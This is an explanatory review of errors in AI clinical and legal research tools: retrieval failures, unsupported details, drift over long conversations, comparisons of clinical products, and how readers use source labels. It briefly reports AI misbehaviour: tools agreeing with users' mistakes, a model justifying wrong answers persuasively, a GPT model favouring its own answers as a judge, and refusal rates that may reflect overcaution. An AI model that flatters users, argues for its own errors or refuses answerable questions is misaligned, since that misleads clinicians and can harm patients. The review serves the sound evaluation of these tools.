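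In a University of Wisconsin–Madison study of how OpenEvidence uses its sources, Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues asked the tool specific questions about drug treatment. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), from the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, reports mistakes in the dosing of a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply. *Article of Interest* (2026), a note by the librarians' association WHSLA, highlights the inaccurate summaries of sources as a problem that earlier research had largely overlooked.

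The Wisconsin findings show that these errors happen, but not how often, because they come from a few chosen questions. Almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use the tool, according to the company, so even rare dosing errors would matter.

General chatbots have done worse, at least in older tests. In February 2025, researchers asked five public chatbots ten questions in each of five categories, including cancer and vaccines. About half of the answers were poor, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which appears to discuss the same audit, notes that the audit used adversarial prompts, so its results are a weak guide to ordinary use.

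#### What eighteen experts found

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on where answers lose the support of their sources. The researchers tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, with and without retrieval on 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They used expert answers to list the "must-have" facts for each question, 1,924 in all. Eighteen medical experts then checked which of these facts appeared in the retrieved passages and in the models' answers.

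The search returned few useful passages. Of the 16 it returned for each question, only 21.8% contained any must-have fact, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together the passages covered 40.7% of the must-have facts. The models then chose poorly from them. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited fewer than half of the relevant ones available. Llama's choices were about as precise, but it cited only 27.4% of the relevant passages. In addition, 34.5% of Llama's citations matched no retrieved passage, and when the researchers checked a sample of these, they could not confirm that 77.2% of them existed.

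Kim and colleagues call a passage relevant if it contains a must-have fact. This is stricter than requiring the passage to support the sentence that cites it, so their figures are not directly comparable with citation precision as defined above.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were factual throughout fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The researchers then compared how many must-have facts the models stated, depending on what had happened to the evidence:

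| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

When the search missed a fact, the models were less likely to state it than when they answered from memory. Poor retrieval can therefore make a model leave out things it knows. The pattern is a correlation, and the experts agreed only moderately about factuality (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the smaller differences are uncertain.

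These results look very different from those of Vollmer and colleagues, who cut hallucinations from 42% to 4% by searching one oral-cancer guideline. On 20 questions about a second guideline, which covers jawbone damage from certain drugs, the rate fell from 40% to 4%. Both guidelines contained the answers, whereas Kim and colleagues searched a mixed medical collection, and their searches often returned nothing useful.

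### The same question after ten exchanges

Most tests use a new session for each question, but a doctor may ask a tool many questions in a row. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a long conversation affects the answers. Their system searched a single document, the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline on chronic coronary syndromes. It split the text into chunks of 1,000 characters, retrieved the five closest to the question and passed them to GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model.

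The test question concerned a patient who had bypass surgery after a heart attack. It covered which antiplatelet (clot-preventing) treatment such patients should take for life, how strongly the guideline recommends it, and when they might take two antiplatelet drugs for a limited time.

To simulate a consultation, another model wrote 50 questions on related topics, and the system answered them. The researchers asked the test question 100 times with no earlier conversation, and 100 times each after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of these exchanges. GPT-5 judged whether the retrieved text supported each answer.

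With no earlier conversation, 5% of the answers contained unsupported statements. After ten exchanges, 40% did, and the rate then stayed between 37% and 44% up to 50 exchanges. The researchers tested no length between zero and ten exchanges, so the increase may have begun after one or two.

#### How the search lost the question

Jung and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the retriever, the part of the system that searches, which used the conversation as well as the new question. In a fresh session, it found the passage that recommends lifelong aspirin after bypass surgery. After ten exchanges, it returned a passage about a different group, patients who had received stents and also needed anticoagulants. That passage was more similar to the conversation than to the question.

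The explanation is plausible, but the study did not isolate the retriever's effect. The model that wrote the answer also received the conversation and may have introduced some of the errors itself. A direct test would be to search with the question alone while keeping the conversation in the model's prompt. If the retriever caused the errors, the rate should fall back towards 5%.

An example in the paper also suggests that the failures were milder than a reader might assume from the 40% figure. The answer after ten exchanges still recommended lifelong aspirin and graded the recommendation correctly, and the judge found support for this in the supplied text. The judge objected to two other grades, "Class IIb, Level B" for a short course of two drugs and "Class I" for a 12-month course, neither of which appeared in the supplied text. Jung and colleagues describe the recommendation class as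 incorrect, but the judge found only that the supplied text didn't support it. The 40% figure measures failures of groundedness, and the share of answers with harmful advice may be much lower.

With 100 runs at each length, the rise from 5% to 40% is unlikely to be due to chance. But all the runs used one question, one system and one simulated conversation, and the effect might be larger or absent with other questions. The study also relied on an automated judge and did not report how often people agreed with it.

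A doctor who has checked several of the tool's answers early in a session and found them correct may stop checking and miss later errors, which are worded just as confidently.

### Legal research tools in 2024

In an older but unusually thorough test, Magesh and colleagues put 202 preregistered queries to three commercial legal research tools between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

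| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About one in six |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | One in three |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About one in six |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, which partly explains why it didn't fully answer so many queries. Even with this narrower collection, almost as many of its remaining answers were hallucinated as accurate. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement.

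LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues note that the claim is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

The rates are now history. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and the underlying models have improved greatly since. The queries were also deliberately hard, with many about changes in the law or disagreements between courts, so the rates never described everyday use. The study remains valuable for its close reading of the errors. The researchers compared each hallucinated answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved and listed the likely causes:

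| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A failure could have several causes, and the researchers could not see exactly which text each model had received, but the tools clearly failed in different ways. A better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw often found useful documents but misread them.

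### Sorting failures by cause

A wrong dose looks the same to a doctor whatever caused it, but each cause needs a different repair. Developers can usually identify the cause if they keep the retrieved passages along with the answer:

| What the record shows | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No passage contains the needed fact | Nothing relevant retrieved | Rewrite the search, filter the results, or decline to answer |
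| A passage contains the fact, and the answer distorts it | Right passage misread | Check each claim against its passage |
| The answer includes a detail found in no passage | Unsupported detail added | Flag or remove the detail, or look it up in a database |
| The answer matches the passage, but current guidance differs | Source outdated | Remove or update the source before the search |

The retrieved text alone is enough to identify most of these causes, but developers need an up-to-date reference to spot an outdated source.

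#### Nothing relevant retrieved

A search can fail because the question doesn't name the issue. When Magesh and colleagues asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash, the legal research tool Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, which a lawyer would have worked out before searching.

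Kim and colleagues tested a remedy for this. They had the system reformulate each query using a written rationale, then discarded irrelevant passages with a filter trained on the experts' judgements. On 2,374 exam-style questions, the combination gave higher average accuracy than ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested. Llama-3.1-8B also gained 5.0 percentage points on published clinical cases. On 2,019 records of real skin consultations, the accuracy of its first diagnosis rose by 10.5 points.

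This is the best-tested of the four remedies, but it helps weaker models most. The two strongest models did no better with the improved retrieval than with none. With these models, retrieval may still help by giving readers a source to check and by supplying facts newer than the training data, which exam questions seldom require.

In a long conversation, the program could search with only the latest question, as Jung and colleagues recommend, though they did not test this. The search would fail on a follow-up such as "What about older patients?", which makes no sense alone. The program could first rewrite the follow-up as a complete question that names the drug and the condition. Rewriting could introduce mistakes, so developers should repeat the 100-run test with this step in place.

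#### Right passage misread

Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States* when it wrote that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has had part of the money returned. In another answer, it presented a position on digital property as a court's, although the cited passage described it as the defendant's. A reader who clicked the link would find the right case but might not read far enough to notice the error.

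Misreading was a smaller problem in Vach and colleagues' study of German guidelines on stroke and narrowed neck arteries, where most wrong answers came from failing to find the right text. Guidelines state their recommendations directly, whereas a court opinion also sets out the losing side's arguments and the rulings it overturns, which a model has to distinguish from the decision. Research papers fall between the two, because a finding may apply only to certain patients. The Wisconsin miscarriage example is an error of this sort.

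The usual remedy is to split the answer into single claims and compare each with its source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that ordinary retrieval omits this step, and that a system should trace and correct every claim in a long answer. The check must establish whether the passage supports the claim for this patient or jurisdiction, since a check for matching words would have passed the digital-property answer. A second model can do much of this, but for high-risk advice a person should review at least a sample of the claims it accepts.

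#### Unsupported detail added

Models tend to add details that make a correct answer look complete. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, apparently because of a suggestion in a 1996 case. The recommendation grades in the cardiology study are a milder example.

Deleting every unsupported statement would raise groundedness but could also remove a lot of correct information. In the test by Kim and colleagues, 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements that cited an irrelevant passage were still factual, so deleting them all would remove about 20 true statements for every false one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio would be about six to one. A visible "no source found" label is a better default, with deletion reserved for details that could cause harm if wrong, such as doses.

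For those details, Jung and colleagues propose checking the answer against a structured database of doses and recommendation classes. Once the facts are in the database, the comparison is simple, and it would have caught a wrong dose or recommendation class however long the conversation was. They have not tested this check, and it works only for facts that curators have entered.

#### Source itself outdated

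Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, but its tool still used text from such cases in its answers. When asked about a rule governing which disputes a court of equity can decide, the tool stated the rule correctly, then added an uncited exception from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its text first and then added citations, leaving out any red-flagged case, which would hide the source of the statements most likely to be false.

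Models that choose their own references vary in how recent those references are. In a small test in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, GPT-4o cited guidelines from 2022 and 2023, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cited guidelines mostly from 2021 and 2022. DeepSeek-R1 cited the most recent sources but fabricated one of its references.

The remedy is to remove or mark superseded documents before the search, so that the model never treats them as current. There is little direct evidence of how much this improves answers. The Westlaw example does suggest that the timing matters, because flagging only the finished citations leaves the outdated text in the answer. Date filters also need exceptions, since a lawyer may want an overruled case to trace how the law changed, and a doctor may need the 2018 guideline to understand an old prescription. In those cases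 the program can supply the old document with a note of what replaced it and when.

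## Curated clinical assistants compared with general models

Several companies market clinical assistants to doctors as a safer alternative to general chatbots. These assistants usually answer from guidelines, peer-reviewed research and expert summaries (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). If vetted sources make advice better, such products should outperform general models. Three research groups published comparisons in summer 2026. One found that the general models gave better answers, and the other two favoured the clinical tools.

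### What the companies disclose

OpenEvidence is free for US clinicians and earns money from drug and device advertisements, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). It licenses content from journals such as NEJM and JAMA. MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone* also lists the National Comprehensive Cancer Network and the Cochrane Library as partners. EMARKETER, a market research firm, puts the searchable collection at 35 million peer-reviewed items. At that size, the collection is closer to a licensed index of literature than to a curated knowledge base. EMARKETER also reports the company's claims that the tool does not hallucinate and will not answer without concrete evidence.

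UpToDate Expert AI belongs to Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns the UpToDate reference site. An individual subscription costs about $699 a year, according to the *Peer Review File* of a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*.

The researchers describe the architecture of both systems as unknown. Outsiders cannot see the systems' instructions or how their search selects sources. In 2026, Doximity, which makes a competing assistant, published *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools*, in which physicians made 1,315 side-by-side comparisons. In 67% of them, they rated the preferred answer "nearly the same" or a "bit better". The company attributes this to the tools' reliance on comparable underlying language models. If Doximity is right, the products differ mainly in their sources, search, instructions and layout.

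### The *Nature Medicine* study

In December 2025, researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York posted their first results in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared the two clinical tools with three general models on 1,000 public test questions. The journal's reviewers objected that no physician had rated the answers blind and that the questions might have been in the models' training data.

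The published version appeared on 12 June 2026 as Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues' *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. It used newer general models and had three parts:

- 500 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the US medical licensing exam
- 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, which comes with a scoring guide for each one
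- 100 real questions that clinicians had put to NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during their work

Three language models graded the HealthBench answers by majority vote. Twelve US physicians rated the answers to the real questions without knowing which system wrote them, with three of the twelve scoring each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. For this part, the researchers added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with ordinary search results. The public test scores below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the other figures from the *Peer Review File*.

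| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' mean rating (1–4) | Real questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 | 19% |

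All twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the clinical tools. They agreed less about individual answers. Their agreement scores were 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement, although 89% to 95% of their ratings were within one point of each other. The overall ranking is therefore more reliable than the rating of any one answer.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84, and the researchers suggest that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The physicians' written comments only partly support this. In 101 optional notes on low-scoring answers, the researchers counted four factual errors by OpenEvidence and three each by GPT-5.2 and Claude. But they counted 12 omissions of safety-critical information by OpenEvidence, compared with two to four by each general model. They devised these categories afterwards, so the counts are only a rough guide.

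UpToDate's refusals may have been appropriate if its sources did not contain an answer, but the 19% refusal rate does not measure how often that was the case. OpenEvidence refused no more than 3% of the questions, so either its collection covered nearly all of them or its threshold for "concrete evidence" is low.

The physicians also flagged harmful content and hallucinations, and neither differed significantly between the systems (P = 0.55 and P = 0.42). This does not show that the systems are equally safe. If one tool gave harmful advice on 1% of questions and another on 3%, a test with 100 questions would usually miss the difference.

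#### Search and citations

The general models had web search enabled in every run, so the study compared products that search vetted literature with strong models that could search the open web. Its results are therefore not evidence against retrieval. Physicians rated Google's AI Overview, a free summary of web results, about as highly as both clinical tools, so access to licensed journals brought no clear advantage in the ratings.

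The researchers did not assess citation quality, which they acknowledged after a reviewer raised it. Sound references make an answer easier for a doctor to check, and a tool with licensed full texts should have an advantage in providing them. But an answer with good references can still be wrong, as the Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence's dosing errors showed.

### Objections and replies

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence sent the journal's editors a letter demanding a retraction and a public apology. Some of the letter's objections repeated points the reviewers had already made.

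MedQA and HealthBench are public, so general models may have learned the answers in training. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that his company had chosen not to train on them. The researchers concede the risk of contamination, but reply that general models also outscored clinical tools on the NYU questions, which had never been public. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company's new Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA in September 2026. The risk Nadler raised also makes a perfect score on a public test weak evidence of good advice.

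Timing also favoured the general models on the public tests. The researchers ran those tests on OpenEvidence in September 2025 and on UpToDate in November, but on the general models in February 2026. They asked all the systems the real questions that same month.

In the first version of their paper, Vishwanath and colleagues used only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade answers to HealthBench, OpenAI's own benchmark, and an OpenAI model came first. They later replaced it with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models that were being compared. One reviewer objected that this was still circular, and the researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

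The researchers released their scoring guide and sample questions but not the full set of 100. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and OpenEvidence complained that the selection process was unclear. Keeping the questions private prevents models from training on them, but it means outsiders can't check whether the questions suited one type of tool.

The clinical tools offered no API (a connection that lets a program send questions automatically), so the researchers typed every question into a browser. They reached the general models through APIs. The researchers declined a reviewer's suggestion to match the answers' length or format, because layout is part of what clinicians use. That is sensible for comparing products, but it means the ratings combine the quality of the advice with its presentation.

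OpenEvidence alleges that the NYU researchers had asked for API access to power an in-house assistant, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the university and journal required. Because the physicians did not know which system they were rating, a grievance could not easily have influenced their ratings, but it could have influenced the choice of questions. This is another reason to let an independent group inspect the questions.

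### The preprint that favoured OpenEvidence

Three days after the NYU study appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, Palmer reports. They posted their results less than two weeks later. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June. OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answered them, again with web search enabled for the general models. In each comparison, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and chose the better one on five criteria. The main measure was:

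win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

It runs from −100%, if physicians always preferred the other answer, to 100%. The main analysis gave these results for three of the criteria:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% | +38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% | −14.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% | −2.7% |
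| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% | −22.1% |

When OpenEvidence was compared with GPT-5.5, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time, and rated the two about equal in the remaining 40.3%. GPT-5.5's answers were usually shorter, and every system scored better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. Length alone does not explain OpenEvidence's lead, because its accuracy score was still +17.2% when its answer was shorter.

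In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without citations, so their source-quality scores reflect how well sourced an answer seemed. A separate group saw the citations and gave OpenEvidence a larger lead, +59.3%. But the median comparison took about two minutes, which leaves little time to open references and check them. This study, too, does not establish whether the citations supported the answers.

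#### The company's part

None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Feng planned the statistical analysis with two colleagues before seeing the data and carried it out without knowing which system was which. The team has published the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check the results more fully than they can check NYU's.

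These safeguards do less to prevent bias in the sample than in the analysis. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. Just over half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers for accuracy, but by a smaller margin (22.6%, compared with 33.8% among account holders), so loyalty can explain only part of the lead.

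The source of the questions may matter more. The NYU study's questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask GPT, and Feng and colleagues' came from physicians who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool that doctors had written the questions for did best. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions tended to be short, while those in the preprint were far longer. Feng and colleagues also tested 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence's users, and OpenEvidence's accuracy lead shrank to 14.1%. But it still led on HealthBench, where it had trailed badly in the NYU study. The grading method must therefore also matter, unless newer versions of the systems explain the reversal.

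Feng and colleagues also had the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. All three usually agreed with the physicians on which system was best but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians' (−0.20). These results support the objection to NYU's panel of AI judges.

### The Stanford–Harvard study

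The third comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026), used 100 cases based on written requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, rather than questions from either product. Each case had a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly needed).

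A system could cause harm by recommending a bad action, such as prescribing opioids for a simple urinary infection, or by leaving out a necessary one, such as prescribing a suitable antibiotic for that infection. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

The main analysis covered 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools (OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health), but not UpToDate Expert AI. The clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the language models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

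This is stronger evidence for the clinical tools than the preprint, because the cases did not come from the tools' users and the researchers designed the test before the companies agreed to take part. Language models generated the list of possible actions and graded the answers, which could have favoured general models, yet the clinical tools still scored higher. The automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. However, it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, so an answer that spelled everything out would score higher than a short one with the same meaning.

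The result also conflicts with the NYU raters' notes, in which OpenEvidence had more safety-critical omissions than any other system. Short chatbot questions and full specialist consultations call for different kinds of answer, so a tool may be thorough with only one of them.

When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that asked for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The researchers suggest that the clinical tools already had carefully tailored hidden instructions. Part of the tools' original advantage may have come from those instructions rather than from their sources. The clinical tools as a group still outperformed the four best general models with the prompt, so such instructions don't explain the whole gap. The study did not evaluate citations.

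#### A trial with physicians

The researchers also gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each, two to complete with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with anything they liked. The physicians' plans were better when they had access to AI, but many plans left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made, and they still scored below those of leading models working alone. Because the assigned assistant was a general model, the trial did not test whether a curated tool helps physicians more.

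Companies have nevertheless used the study in their marketing. OpenEvidence announced that physicians free to use any resource had chosen its tool more often than all other external AI chatbots combined, which measures popularity rather than accuracy. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claims first place for its own assistant, and Doximity advertised that it had outranked OpenEvidence, but the study found no statistically significant differences between the four clinical tools.

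### What 271 million questions reveal

In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis in JAMA of how clinicians use OpenEvidence. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises the data. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions. The number of monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were the heaviest users by questions per month. Among physicians, those within ten years of graduation used the tool most relative to their share of the workforce.

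About half of the questions (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Physicians asked about treatment more than twice as often as about diagnosis (33.1% compared with 13.9%). Most published evaluations concentrate on diagnosis and exam questions, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the analysis, so treatment, the most common use, is among the least tested.

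The analysis did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether patients benefited. The tool's popularity is not evidence of accuracy either, because a fast, free tool can attract users despite its mistakes if users seldom notice them. Nadler argues that doctors learn how far to trust the tool by first asking questions they can already answer. But between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field, where errors are hardest to spot. A doctor who finds the tool reliable on familiar subjects may trust it too much on unfamiliar ones.

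Three of the JAMA authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses content to the company. Patel and Jena also co-wrote the preprint that favoured the company's tool. These ties matter less for counts of users and questions than they would for a study of accuracy.

### What a comparison of products can show about curation

Each study compared finished products, which differ in their language model, sources, search method, hidden instructions and layout, so any of these could explain a higher score. The NYU results show that vetted literature does not guarantee better advice than a general model with web search. They do not show that vetted literature makes advice worse, because a weaker language model or a confusing layout could have cancelled out its benefit. Similarly, the Stanford–Harvard results support using the clinical tools for specialist-style consultations, but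 do not show that the tools' sources made them safer.

A hospital choosing between products can largely ignore this, provided that the test questions resemble those its own doctors ask. It matters a great deal to someone building a tool and deciding whether to pay for journal licences or editors, because that decision needs a test in which only the sources change. The neurology whitelisting study came closest. It restricted the same models to trusted sites and their answers improved, though its questions came from those sites.

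OpenEvidence could run a better test by having its own system answer the same consultation cases with its licensed library, with open web search and with no sources, keeping the language model, instructions and format the same. Specialists who did not know which version they were reading would then rate the advice and check each cited sentence against its source. Outside researchers would need the company's help to run this test because they cannot change what the tool searches.

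## How readers use source labels and what regulators require

Source labels and evidence grades prevent errors only if readers act on them. Specialists in a study have time and instructions to check each citation, while a doctor between appointments may have neither. The information the tool shows next to a statement affects how much a reader can check in the time available.

### Three aids to checking a fact

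Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three such aids. They asked 162 US adults, recruited online, to check details that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The five details per article were the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30% of the details were wrong. The researchers had prompted the model to write plausible errors, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

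A third of the participants had the whole article as evidence. Another third had the three paragraphs that a BM25 keyword search matched most closely to the answer. The rest had an explanation of the answer written by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from 2025.

| Measure (group average) | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
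| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the facts (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

Both shortcuts saved time and effort, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes. About 70% of the answers were right. The explanation group accepted far too many answers and was significantly worse at spotting the wrong ones.

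If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the averages imply that readers with explanations accepted roughly 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for readers with the full article and 19% for readers with passages. But they also accepted 98% of the right answers, compared with 91% for readers with the full article and 84% for readers with passages. The two kinds of mistake have very different consequences in medicine, where a doctor who doubts a correct dose loses a few minutes looking it up elsewhere, while one who accepts a wrong dose may harm a patient.

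The test may have understated how useful explanations can be. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. A model told to look for errors might help readers more. But an advice tool that explains its own recommendation is usually justifying it, so the result is still a reason for caution about such tools.

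Participants' trust in the first AI, which had extracted the facts, rose, but they did not trust the explanations any more than the passages or the article. Trust in the first AI correlated with how many answers people accepted (r = 0.57), while trust in the evidence did not (r = 0.06). A developer who only asks users whether they trust the source labels could therefore miss that the labels are making them less careful.

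In an exploratory analysis, the differences between the aids also depended on the type of fact. For short facts such as a location, accuracy was similar with all three aids. For lists and summaries, readers with the full article were significantly more accurate than readers with explanations. They were also more accurate than readers with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people worked faster with passages than with full texts but missed more key information. Much clinical advice is closer to a summary than to a location, because it combines a treatment with conditions and exceptions that may be pages apart.

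The participants were members of the public reading news articles, and clinicians checking advice in their own field might catch more errors. The study also provides little evidence of how often people open a source, because the researchers excluded articles for which a participant had never opened the PDF, or had opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They did not include a group without any evidence, so they could not test whether the mere presence of a citation raises trust. Researchers could test this by attaching irrelevant sources to some answers, then recording readers' trust and whether they opened the links.

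### Automation bias and the cost of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The FDA's 2026 guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a doctor prescribes 40 mg of drug X because a tool displays that dose. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. For example, a doctor does not order a heart tracing because the tool never mentioned one.

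Source labels can help only with errors in what an answer states, since a missing statement has no label. This is a serious limit because most of the severe errors in the Stanford–Harvard study of clinical assistants were omissions. A tool could reduce omissions by comparing its answer with a checklist from the guideline.

Even for statements that do appear, checking has to be cheap. A simple model shows why. Checking is worthwhile if

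p · d · h > c

where p is the probability that the statement is wrong, d is the probability that the check reveals the error, h is the harm avoided and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that 1% of statements are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and an error costs the equivalent of two hours' work. The check is then worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 120 minutes, or about 58 seconds. Reading a short passage may take less than that, but searching a long guideline will take more. For a dose that could kill a patient, h is so large that even a slow check pays.

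When a tool becomes more accurate, the probability of an error, p, falls and fewer checks seem worth the time, but each remaining error does as much harm as before. Readers don't make this calculation explicitly, and automation bias leads them to underestimate p.

At 33 seconds per statement, checking an answer with 20 statements would take 11 minutes, and guidelines are harder to read than news articles. Few doctors will do that for every question, so a good label should also help them decide which statements to check.

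### Comparing label designs

| Design | What the reader learns at once | What remains to check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour for the type of source | Whether a statement came from the curated base, a paper, the web or the model | Whether the source supports the statement | Readers take green to mean "correct" |
| Linked passage | The words behind the statement | Whether the passage leaves out a condition stated elsewhere | Readers see a link and don't open it |
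| "No curated source found" | That the statement needs another source | Whether the statement is true | Readers ignore it if it appears too often |

Irons and colleagues tested something close to the second design, and their results favour it over a written justification. The passage should appear beside the statement so that readers don't have to open a link.

Colour coding is the fastest kind of source label to read and the least informative. It can draw attention to the one web-sourced sentence in an answer, but a green label on an outdated curated entry would make the outdated information more convincing. A date next to the colour would reduce this risk. The tool should also name the source type in words, since some readers cannot distinguish the colours.

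Clinicians also judge sources in more detail than a few colours can express. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) worked for eight months with seven cancer research teams on a tool that extracts facts from patient notes. The clinicians knew where to find the relevant information and judged a note's reliability from its context, but they struggled to convey this to the model. Only two of the 14 extraction tasks succeeded without significant revision. The work concerned research data rather than advice, but its findings are another reason for a label to name the document as well as its category.

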